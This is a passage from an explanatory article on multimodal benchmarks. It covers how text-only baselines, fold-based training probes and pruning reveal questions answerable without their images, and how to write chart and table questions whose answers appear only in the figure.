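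These results don't show what a model does when it has the image. Dang and colleagues found that in 42% of the errors models made with the image, the model had chosen the same wrong option without it. They read this as the model sticking to its prior and disregarding the image. Some of the matches must be due to chance, perhaps up to a quarter of the errors on questions with four options. In other cases, the model may have looked at the image, misread it and returned to the answer it would have given without it. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of the five models, at 47%, but it made so few errors that these repeated ones accounted for only 5.5% of all questions.

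## Training a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions

Removing the images shows what a model can already answer from the text, but not what it could answer after training on similar questions. For example, most counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about distances and counts in rooms, have the answer 2. A model that has never seen the benchmark has not learned this pattern, so it can get a low text-only score when the images are silently removed. Training it on a few hundred of the counting questions with their answers would probably teach it the pattern.

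Developers train models on questions like these. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions about other rooms from VSI-Bench's templates and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Because the two gains were so similar, the scores with video alone would give the misleading impression that the model had become far better at judging rooms by eye.

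Prompting and training also give different results on text benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the ten answer options from MMLU-Pro questions without the questions. It picked the correct option 23% of the time when they only prompted it, and 41% after they trained it on the options of other questions. Some of the clues in the options are obvious in hindsight. In one physics question, only the correct option had no unit.

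### Hypothesis-only baselines

The method comes from research on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer should depend on both sentences, and in 2018 several groups tested whether it did by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on SNLI, a large dataset whose premises are photo captions. Their classifier used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and it labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

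They traced this to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The workers saw a caption, wrote one sentence for each label, and took predictable shortcuts. They often contradicted a caption by using a word like "nobody" or replacing the photo's dog with a cat. For an implied sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because the sample implied sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" turned out to give away the label.

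Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, and on six of them their model did better than always guessing the most common label. They pointed out that such a model might succeed because it knows things about the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, or because it has learned accidental patterns in the dataset. Its accuracy doesn't show which of these explains its success.

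### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues carried the method over to multimodal benchmarks, with the image as the missing input, and added a way to separate the two explanations. Their Test-set Stress-Test, first posted in November 2025 and later revised, compares the same language model before and after training. Most multimodal benchmarks come without training questions, so the model trains on part of the test set:

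1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions and answer options.
2. Score a language model, here Qwen2-7B, on every question before any training.
3. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
4. Train the model on four folds, with the correct answers, and score it on the fifth.
5. Start again from the original model with a different fold held out, until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

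The score on a multiple-choice question is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Numerical questions give partial credit for close answers. The held-out score of a question $x$ is its bias score, $s(x)$, and the benchmark's score is the average over all $n$ questions:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s(x).$$

If $Z$ is the same average before training, the gain from training is

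$$\Delta = T - Z.$$

The same subtraction works for a single question. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct answer to a counting question before training and 0.60 after. The bias score is 0.60, of which 0.35 came from training on the rest of the benchmark. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

The results below are in percent. CV-Bench contains questions about the number, position and distance of objects in single images. MMStar's designers had already used text-only models to filter out questions that didn't need their images.

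| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not reported |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores. The GPT-4o column gives the share of correct answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

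The two benchmarks with large gains both build their questions from templates. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. General knowledge gives little reason to expect this pattern, but a model can learn it by training on the other folds.

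MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answered more than half of its multiple-choice questions without images, yet training Qwen2-7B on the benchmark did not raise its score. Brown and colleagues conclude that models can answer MMMU questions without images mostly because of what they learned before training on the benchmark. This seems right, but that explanation covers memorised test questions as well as knowledge of chemistry or art history, and subtracting the score before training removes the effect of both. The lack of improvement also depends on the scoring method. When the score was the share of correct answers instead of the probability of the correct option, training raised it by 5.4 points.

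Training the model is worth the extra work because it can reveal differences between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would look about equally resistant to shortcuts in a blind test. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The gain can come from more than patterns in the answers. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter, and training stopped this. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from a random guess. If they had counted them as wrong, the gain would have been about 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and some of it would have come from learning the answer format. Training might also help the model use knowledge it already had but didn't use when prompted, such as the usual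 size of a dishwasher.

### Finding the patterns and avoiding false alarms

Because a language model's score doesn't show a designer what to fix, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the name of the object in the question. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relies on frequent answers. It depended almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. The benchmark's dishwashers average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of just 3 cm, while its ceiling lights average 72 cm, with a standard deviation of 56 cm. A designer could therefore drop the questions about dishwashers, whose size is easy to guess from the name alone, and keep those about ceiling lights.

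If a feature of the held-out question mistakenly uses that question's own correct answer, the forest's accuracy will be inflated, which can suggest shortcuts that don't exist. To check for this, Brown and colleagues recommend shuffling the held-out answers and confirming that none of the features change.

Related questions cause a similar problem when they are in different folds. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold lowered the random forest's overall VSI-Bench score from 43.0 to 38.8, but lowered the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0. On a chart benchmark, all questions about one chart should be in the same fold, and perhaps all questions from one paper.

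The danger is greater when a benchmark contains each question twice. Chandak and colleagues report that a trained model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro from the answer options alone, where chance is 10%. They pooled two subsets that pose the same questions, once as text and once in a screenshot. If they split the pool randomly in half without keeping the two versions of each question together, about half of the held-out questions would have had a twin in the training half. A model that memorized those answers and guessed the rest would score about 55% without learning any general pattern. The result may still reflect real shortcuts, but it would be more convincing if both versions of each question were kept in the same half.

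### Pruning with a random control

Removing questions with high bias scores is the simplest response, but it can create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word would then appear mostly under the other two labels, and a classifier could learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. Similarly, deleting enough counting questions whose answer is 2 would make 2 a poor guess and another number a good one.

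Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning removes questions in batches, starting with those that have the highest scores. After each batch, it retrains the text-only probe on the remaining questions and recalculates their scores. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The loop follows AFLite, an earlier method for filtering datasets.

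They compare each pruned benchmark with versions from which they removed the same number of questions at random. After they pruned 100 of the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set, the image gain of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Across 1,000 random removals of 100 questions, the image gain ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the pruning had no detectable effect.

Brown and colleagues expected this, since the stress test had found little to remove from MMMU. They admit the result is weak evidence, because the same model's image gain also barely changed on a pruned version of VSI-Bench, where there was plenty to remove.

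Pruning worked better on VSI-Bench with the version of LLaVA-Video-7B that had trained on the 10,000 template questions, though the improvement was small. The model's image gain was 12.4 points on the full benchmark and 14.1 to 14.7 after the procedure removed 54% of the questions, working within each question type. Removing as many questions at random left the gain at 12.2 to 12.4. A lighter version of the procedure, which removed 19.5% of the questions and ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, made almost no difference.

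### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues also released a pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, but made it by hand. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, using answer statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. These are the scores for LLaVA-Video-7B before and after it trained on the template questions:

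| Model | Questions | With video | Without video | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Full benchmark | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Before training | Debiased | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After training | Full benchmark | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After training | Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The trained model's text-only score fell by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4. Removing a random 54% of the questions left the image gain at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. The image gain improved more for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, rising from 19.2 to 26.0. For the other five models, it changed by at most 2.2 points. Their text-only scores were lower to begin with, so the filters had less to remove.

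Cutting the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362 increases random error by nearly half. It also changes what the benchmark measures, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues advise against treating the filtered set as a direct replacement for VSI-Bench.

The debiased questions still contain shortcuts. Training raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score on them by 17.4 points with video and by 11.7 without. The model could therefore achieve two-thirds of the gain without video, down from about nine-tenths on the full benchmark. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the stress test on the debiased set.

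Some later papers have treated the debiased set as cleaner than these results suggest. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes the remaining items as questions that a text-only model can't answer from non-visual patterns, which is hard to reconcile with a text-only score that rises from 20.3 to 32.0 after training. *SIMS-V* (2025), which trains video models on simulated rooms, presents gains of 7.7 and 5.4 points on the debiased set as confirmation of genuine visual reasoning. Both gains are smaller than the gain LLaVA-Video-7B achieved without any video, though simulated rooms may not share all of VSI-Bench's patterns. Only a text-only score for the newly trained models could rule out non-visual patterns as the explanation.

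*Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) relies on the size of the drop instead. Its two models each scored 6.3 points lower on the debiased set, one falling from 62.7 to 56.4, and the paper takes this as a sign of robust spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before training on the template questions and 8.4 points afterwards. A loss of 6.3 points falls between these two, so it doesn't show how much of a model's skill comes from shortcuts.

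### The text-only model for chest X-rays

The text-only model that outscored frontier models and radiologists on ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, came from a larger experiment of the same kind. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one used a separate training set, which ReXVQA provides. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 public questions in that set. This language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions.

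The human baseline is probably weaker than the word "radiologists" suggests. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, on 200 sampled cases. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. If Asadi and colleagues used these scores, the text-only model beat the three residents' average of about 71%.

The way Pal and colleagues produced the questions may explain much of how a model could do this without X-rays. GPT-4o, which never saw the X-ray, turned each radiologist's written report into bullet points, and then into a question with one correct and three wrong options. Pal and colleagues used the same pipeline for the training and test questions, so any patterns in how GPT-4o phrased correct answers or invented wrong ones would appear in both. Holding out the test questions prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can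 still learn these patterns from the training questions.

Expert review is unlikely to catch such habits. Radiologists checked samples of the questions for clinical quality, factual accuracy and agreement with the X-ray, and found that only one in 200 did not match its image. A question can pass all these checks and still follow a pattern that is visible only across thousands of questions.

Results on text benchmarks suggest that language models leave such patterns in the answer options they write. MMLU-Pro extends an older benchmark, MMLU, from four options per question to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer from the options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Since chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, the share of questions the model could solve without guessing rose from about 19% to 34%.

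Using a different language model to write the test questions might not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on human-written ones. This suggests that different models' writing shares some patterns.

Some of what the X-ray model learned may have been medical knowledge. From 100,000 questions, a model can learn which findings are common in chest X-rays and which are rare. It can also learn patterns in how the questions were written. Neither requires looking at an X-ray, but only the medical knowledge would help with a new patient. One way to separate the two would be to have radiologists write new questions about the same X-rays and see how far the model's score falls.

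### Limits of the probe, and its use on charts

A text-only probe needs enough questions to learn patterns from. With five folds, it trains on about 4,100 questions from VSI-Bench but fewer than 700 from MMMU, which could account for some of MMMU's null result. Size doesn't explain all the differences between benchmarks, since the gains were 13.1 points on CV-Bench and 4.1 on Video-MME, which have about 2,600 and 2,700 questions. A specialist chart benchmark with 200 questions would leave only 160 for training, so a gain near zero would be very weak evidence that its questions lack such patterns.

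Even on a large benchmark, the score is a lower bound on what a text-only model could learn, because a stronger model might score higher. The score measures how vulnerable the benchmark is, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has exploited the weakness, since a model under evaluation isn't normally trained on four-fifths of the test answers.

The bias scores of individual questions are less dependable than the benchmark's average. Brown and colleagues used the language model to select 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest to select 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 39. Some of the disagreement may arise because they ranked the language model's selections by gain and the forest's by raw bias score. But replacing the language model, Qwen2-7B, with LLaMA-3-8B also changed about 40% of the 1,000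 highest-ranked questions. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a question but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

Brown and colleagues developed the stress test on spatial and video questions and did not try it on a chart or table benchmark. Nobody else appears to have published such a test. Chart benchmarks are an obvious place to use it because many rely on question templates. *Chart Question Answering* (2022), a survey of the field, found that most of the benchmarks it covered used templates. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) lists several with more than a million template questions each, including PlotQA with 28.9 million.

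Designers of chart datasets have trained text-only models before, using separate training questions instead of folds of the test set. Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) generated over a million yes/no questions for *FigureQA* from 15 templates, such as "Is X the minimum?" They then discarded questions until each type had as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. A text-only network trained on the remaining questions scored 50.01%, almost exactly chance. Templated questions can therefore still depend on their figures if the designer balances the answers, at least for yes/no questions and a network of that period.

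Balancing is harder when the answers are numbers. *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) also used templates, for 3.5 million questions about bar charts. It balanced the yes/no answers and several other question types, and included a baseline trained on the questions alone. One template asks how many items sold more than a given number of units. When the bars range from 1 to 10, the answer will usually be smaller for "more than 8" than for "more than 2". A text-only model could learn this from the wording, and a stress test would measure how much it helps.

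## Writing questions whose answers appear only in the figure or table

The question writer has to choose a fact that only the figure contains, then check that the caption and the rest of the paper don't state or imply it. Balancing the answers across a benchmark removes patterns that a model could learn from other questions, but the model could still get the answer from a caption that states it.

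### Five steps for one question

Suppose the results section of the invented paper with the wheat chart also includes the sentence, "Compost raised yields by half compared with plots given no fertiliser." The caption still says that compost gave the highest yield. A writer could draft a question about the chart as follows.

1. Choose a fact that a reader can get from the figure and that the paper is unlikely to repeat in words. Researchers nearly always describe their main result in the text, so the height of a particular bar is a safer choice than the name of the winning treatment.
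2. Search the caption, the abstract, the body text, the other tables and any supplementary files for the fact, in every form it might take. A writer who wants to ask by what percentage compost changed the yield could search for "50%" and find nothing, yet "by half" gives the answer away.
3. Write the question without naming the trend. "How much did compost raise the yield?" tells the model that the yield went up, while "By how much did the yields differ?" doesn't.
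4. Give a strong model the question, the caption and the full text without the figure, and have it answer several times. If it is right more often than luck would explain, go back to the first step.
5. Ask a second person to answer the question, first from the text and then with the figure. The order matters because nobody can forget a chart they have just seen. The reviewer should fail without the figure and reach the recorded answer with it.

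Here is what happens to two of the leaking questions about the wheat chart.

| Leaking question | Source of the leak | New question | Answer (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatment gave the highest yield? | The caption | How many tonnes per hectare did the highest-yielding treatment give? | 4.5 |
| Which treatment gave the lowest yield? | General knowledge | By how many tonnes per hectare did the yields with mineral fertiliser and with no fertiliser differ? | 1.2 |

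Both new questions keep the original subject but ask for an amount. Readers can learn from the text that compost gave one and a half times the yield of no fertiliser, but it doesn't give yields in tonnes or mention mineral fertiliser. If the paper also listed the yields in a table, readers could answer both questions without the chart, and the writer would do better to pick a different chart.

When a chart doesn't print its values, the grader has to accept answers that are close, but a wide margin also accepts lucky guesses. A model that guesses a yield at random between 2 and 7 tonnes per hectare will be within 0.1 of the right answer 4% of the time, and within 0.5 of it 20% of the time. The margin should be about as wide as a careful human reader's error.

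This procedure rules out questions about the result that readers of the paper care about most. A benchmark that asked only for bar heights would test little more than whether a model can read an axis. One way to avoid this is to ask questions that combine several readings. For example, a writer could ask what share of the gap between no fertiliser and compost was closed by mineral fertiliser. The answer is 80%, and finding it requires all three bars.

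### Instructions to expert writers

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical biology research tasks, had multiple-choice questions about scientific figures and tables. The model received the figure or table as an image without the rest of the paper, so it only had to read the image and pick the best option.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with new open-answer questions. Contracted experts who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related field wrote them. They were told to write figure questions that could be answered only from the figure, not from the paper's main text or any other source. Reviewers checked for this over several rounds of revision.

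There are 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables, and each comes in three versions.

| Version | What the model receives | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The question and an image of the figure or table | Read it |
| Paper | The question and a PDF of the whole paper | Find the right figure or table and read it |
| Retrieval | The question | Find the paper, then the figure or table, and read it |

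For both figures and tables, accuracy was highest on the image version, lower on the paper version and lowest on the retrieval version. Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well frontier models now read figures, and especially tables, given to them directly. The models had much more trouble finding the right paper and the right figure within it.

The lower scores on the paper version suggest that the writers mostly followed their instructions. If the main text had contained many of the answers, supplying it should have raised scores. But this is weak evidence, because a long PDF also makes the figure harder to find, which could lower scores enough to hide a fair amount of leakage. A more direct test would be to delete only the figure from the PDF and run the paper version again. Any score above chance would then come from the text or from memory.

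The retrieval version can also serve as a blind test. Laurent and colleagues ran models both with and without tools such as web search. Without tools, a model is given only the question, so it must recall the answer or guess. This test won't detect caption leakage, because the model isn't given the caption either.

On the task types that appear in both benchmarks, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the task. This drop can't be attributed entirely to the rule about figures, because the questions, the answer format and the need to search all changed at once.

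### Checking whether the instructions worked

In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters how questions are written for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a model that writes the answer.

The first collection was 1,000 pages of scientific papers from the PubLayNet dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two sets of 35 questions about the figures and tables on these pages. It wrote the caption-answerable set from captions and the pixel-only set from the pictures themselves. The captions were short descriptions that GPT-4o had written from the pictures, not the papers' own captions. Four other models then answered the questions with and without access to the pictures.

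| | Caption-answerable | Pixel-only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the caption | 25 of 34 | 0 of 35 |
| Answer is the value of a table cell | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Accuracy with text only | 14–20% | 0% |
| Accuracy with pictures as well | 26–37% | 6–11% |

The prompt required the models to answer only from the passages the system had found, or else abstain, so the score of zero shows that those passages didn't contain the answers. Models allowed to guess might have got some right. With only 35 questions, a score of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

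Comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of what the writer saw, because the sets also differ in what they ask. About two-thirds of the pixel-only questions ask for the value of a cell, but only one of the caption-answerable questions does.

The low scores with pictures come partly from the search. The system passed only its top-ranked picture to the model, and that picture was the right one for just 8 of the 35 pixel-only questions. The 6–11% accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the models read figures.

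Leakage was easier to see in the second collection, which came from SPIQA, a benchmark of questions about figures and tables in computer science papers. Jonah and colleagues took 100 of its papers and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 35 new questions from the pictures, just as it had for the pixel-only set. A program then looked for the answers in the GPT-4o captions and in the text of the papers. It found five in the captions and another four in the papers' prose. About a quarter of the questions leaked, even though the writer had worked from the picture each time. (SPIQA's own questions were not part of this test, so the result does not give their leakage rate.)

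The amount of text probably explains some of the difference between the collections. The PubLayNet questions came from single pages, while the SPIQA questions came with whole papers, which contain many more places where an answer could appear. A question that passes a check against one page may fail a check against the full paper.

Jonah and colleagues conclude that nobody should label a question pixel-only just because its writer was told to make it so. They recommend checking each question against the caption and the exact text the system can search.

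Even this check may miss some questions that can be answered without the figure or table. Text-only systems correctly answered two or three of the 26 SPIQA questions that passed it. The researchers suspect prior knowledge, which is plausible for well-known public papers. The text may also paraphrase the answer, and a program that searches for "50%" will miss "by half". With pictures added, the models did no better, getting between zero and two of the 26 right.

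### Automating the writer and the checker

Checking a whole paper by hand for every question is slow, so several projects have given the work to language models.

*DR Pixel* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to write each draft question from a paper's abstract and a list of detailed facts taken from the full paper. It then puts the drafts through 14 filters, three of which deal with shortcuts. Only 2.33% of the drafts pass all the filters.

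| Reason for keeping a question | Drafts left before the filter | Drafts left after it |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools can't recall the answer | 21.90% | 14.91% |
| Common expectations about machine learning don't predict the answer | 14.91% | 3.35% |
| A model that searches the paper text four times can't answer (figures and tables only) | 3.35% | 2.82% |

The filter for common expectations removed more than three-quarters of the draft questions that reached it. Readers expect, for example, that more data will help, that a paper's proposed method will perform best and that removing a component will hurt performance. Questions about a paper's main finding are especially easy to guess this way, because researchers tend to publish results in which their method performs best.

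The text search removed about a sixth of the remaining drafts. It applied only to questions about figures and tables, so the share of those questions whose answers also appeared in the text must have been higher.

A question can also pass this filter because the search was poor. *DR Pixel* controls for this by running the same search on questions whose answers *are* in the text and dropping the ones the search can't answer. This cut the share of drafts that survived from 2.82% to 2.33%. In the finished benchmark, 216 of the 500 questions rely on text. If the proportion was similar before the final human review, the search failed on roughly a third of the text questions. Some of those may have been mislabeled, but the rest suggest that a text-only checker can easily miss an answer that is in the text.

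Even after automation had removed tens of thousands of bad drafts, people spent about 170 hours reviewing 1,036 of the surviving questions, at about ten minutes each. They rejected 536, edited 393 and accepted only 107 unchanged. They rejected questions mainly because the recorded answer contradicted the paper, no single page was enough to answer the question, or the answer was too open-ended to grade.

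Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas (2026), in *CLEAR*, used a simpler method to test their software, which converts PDFs into text and replaces each figure with a written description. For each paper, one Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent wrote questions from the figure descriptions. It discarded any fact that also appeared in the rest of the text and tried to combine facts from two different images into a question. A second Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent tried to answer each question from the text without the image data, and rejected the question if it succeeded. A person checked the remaining questions.

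The project began with 30 papers and ended with 19 questions. Each question is worth more than five percentage points, so an improvement from 89.5% to 100% that the researchers highlight is a difference of two questions. Nine of the 19 didn't help to separate the systems, because every combination of model and input format answered them correctly in every run. The answer to each of the nine is a number printed in the figure.

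Using the same model to write and validate questions is a weakness, because it is likely to overlook the same paraphrases in both roles. Writing from a description also limits the questions to what the description mentions. In the main test, Claude models received the converted text and could open the original images. Of their 342 answers, 258 were correct and given without opening an image. These questions require the information in the figures, but a model with a good description can usually answer them without seeing the figures.

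### Writing from the text and checking against the figure

*VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead started from the text. A language model split paragraphs that discuss a figure into separate claims and turned the claims into multiple-choice questions. Another model then checked the answers against the figure.

They chose this method because models that write questions from figures often misread them. They checked a sample of 100 questions from ArXivQA, an earlier dataset in which a model wrote the questions from the figures, and found errors in 37. In 19 of these, the question or answer didn't match the figure. Six questions didn't need the figure, such as one that asked what "exponential moving average" refers to.

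Two text filters cut the 261,116 drafts to 55,372. One dropped questions that a model could answer from the caption. The other kept only those that a model could answer from the original paragraph, which ensured that the recorded answer matched the source. The check against the figure reduced the set to 20,272.

Every answer in the final dataset is therefore in the paper's prose. This is fine for the dataset's intended use, because the model is given only the figure, its caption, the question and the options. In a test like the paper version of LABBench2, nearly all of the same questions would be answerable with the figure deleted. Designers therefore need to specify the accompanying text when they say whether a question depends on its figure.

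To see whether the dataset was useful for training, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025. They tested it on CharXiv, a manually curated benchmark of charts from scientific papers, using 4,000 descriptive and 1,000 reasoning questions.

| Training data | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0% | 42.4% |
| VeriSciQA | 69.3% | 44.5% |
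| ArXivQA | 71.4% | 41.0% |

These scores are all with the charts, so without text-only scores for the same models, we can't tell how much of each gain came from better chart reading and how much from learning typical questions and answers. This is a real concern because when researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B on questions in the style of VSI-Bench, it gained almost as much without video as with it. The differences on the reasoning questions are also small. On 1,000 questions, the random error in a score near 42% is about 1.6 points.

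### Starting from a question or from the image alone

A model can write a question by starting from an existing question about the image or from the image alone. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, compared these approaches on 540 images, including 120 charts and other graphics, from 21 existing benchmarks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four questions about each image, each from a different starting point. When it wrote from the image alone, they instructed it not to describe or hint at anything visible.

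Six open models answered the questions with and without the images, and human reviewers corrected the recorded answers. The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

| Starting point | Without the image | With the image | Recorded answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark question, unchanged | 6.4% | 50.3% | not reported |
| Image and original question | 3.5% | 24.0% | 21.9% |
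| Image and simpler questions about it | 5.7% | 33.2% | 11.7% |
| Image, original question and simpler questions | 7.7% | 38.7% | 11.9% |
| Image alone | 3.0% | 18.2% | 42.8% |

The questions written from the image alone were the hardest to answer without it, with individual models scoring between 2.2% and 3.9%. Questions were easiest to answer without the image when the writer had been given the most text.

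However, the differences are only a few points, and they have at least two explanations besides leakage. One is that the questions written from the image alone were also the hardest to answer with the image. Without the image, the six models kept 16% of their accuracy on these questions and 13% on the original questions. By that measure, writing from the image alone didn't make the questions any more dependent on the image.

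The other explanation is errors in the answers. Reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 answers to the questions written from the image alone. A wrong answer key makes a question look dependent on its image, because a model that guesses the correct answer from the text is marked wrong. Singla and colleagues take the high correction rate as a sign that these questions are difficult, which is probably true. But the rate also shows that a designer has to verify the answers before trusting a low text-only score.

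Some models did too poorly on the chart questions for a comparison of their scores with and without images to mean much. With the image, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B and Phi-4 Multimodal each got only 2.5% of the image-alone questions about charts and graphics right, about what they scored on the full set without images. Qwen3.5-9B got 75% of the same questions right, so most of them were answerable. An image gain of zero can mean that the image is unnecessary or that the model can't read it, and comparing several models helps to tell which.

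The blind test covered only the six smaller open models, because Singla and colleagues had a limited budget for commercial ones. A stronger model would probably answer more of the questions without the image. Even so, rewriting an existing question while looking at the image seems a reasonable compromise, because it gave nearly the same text-only score as writing from the image alone, with about half as many wrong answers.

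### Tables in PDFs and in extracted text

The same procedure works for tables, but withholding a table takes more care. Most PDFs produced from a word processor or LaTeX have a text layer that stores the characters on the page and their positions, usually including every table cell. If a tester covers a table with a white box, software can still extract the text underneath. To get a text-only score, the tester also has to delete the table from the text layer.

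In the paper version of LABBench2's table questions, a system might also extract the cells from the text layer without processing the page as an image, so only results from the image version can be evidence of visual reading.

Whether a table question is "pixel-only" can depend on the quality of the text recognition software. Jonah and colleagues ran text recognition on the PubLayNet tables and added the results to the searchable text, yet the text-only systems answered none of the 23 pixel-only questions that ask for a cell value. The software may have garbled those cells, or the search may have failed to return them. With better software, text-only systems could answer some of the same questions.

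Complicated table layouts are hard to convert to text. Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas tested MinerU, a program that converts PDFs, on 30 tables from medical papers and scored the results cell by cell. Accuracy was 87.5% on six simple tables and 75.4% on 24 tables with merged cells or headers that spanned several rows. A question that depends on which columns a header covers is therefore more likely to require the image of the table, at least until the software improves.

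### Questions that need several cells

A question about a single table cell may be answerable from the text, because researchers often quote their most important numbers there. Comparisons between less prominent cells are less likely to appear in the text. Suppose the wheat paper had a table of yields for three treatments over six years. The results section might give the average for compost, but it would probably not give the largest difference between compost and mineral fertiliser in any one year. A reader would have to compare six pairs of cells to find it.

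The search for leaks then has to cover each cell as well as the final answer. The difference of 1.2 tonnes between mineral fertiliser and no fertiliser may appear nowhere in the text, but a model can still calculate it if one paragraph mentions 4.2 and another mentions 3.0. Counting questions are easier to guess because they have few possible answers. "In how many of the six years did compost do better?" has only seven, and a model that has read the caption will rule out the low ones.

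A question that requires several cells depends more on the table's contents, but not on its appearance. To test visual reading, a question has to depend on something missing from the cells' text, such as a colour, a symbol or a small chart inside a cell.

*MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 real tables with flags, logos, maps and charts, and 4,021 questions written by experts in language processing. Every question was meant to involve at least one image, either directly or as a step in the reasoning. When the researchers removed the images but kept the rest of each table, GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, still matched the correct answer exactly on 24% to 39% of the questions, depending on their type. When they replaced the images with accurate written descriptions, it scored 51% to 68% on the three question types they tested this way.

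Many questions that involve an image can be answered without it. The paper gives the example of a football league table that shows each club's win percentage as a bar. A question asks which club has the lowest goal difference among those that won more than half their matches. If the table also lists wins and matches played, a model can calculate the percentages and ignore the bars. A writer can avoid this by checking the other cells for the answer, as well as the text, and by leaving those cells in place during the blind test.

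Charts in office files have a similar problem, because a chart made in a spreadsheet usually comes with the numbers used to draw it. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Picanço Lima Gomes and colleagues (2026) gave commercial AI systems complete Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and asked about their contents, including tables and charts. On the Excel questions, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.1%, while human annotators scored 45.9% after a single pass through the files. These scores are useful for choosing an office assistant, which can use anything in the file. To test chart reading with the same files, a question-writer would have to paste the chart in as a picture and delete the cells it was drawn from.

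## Pairing and altering figures so that the expected answer is wrong

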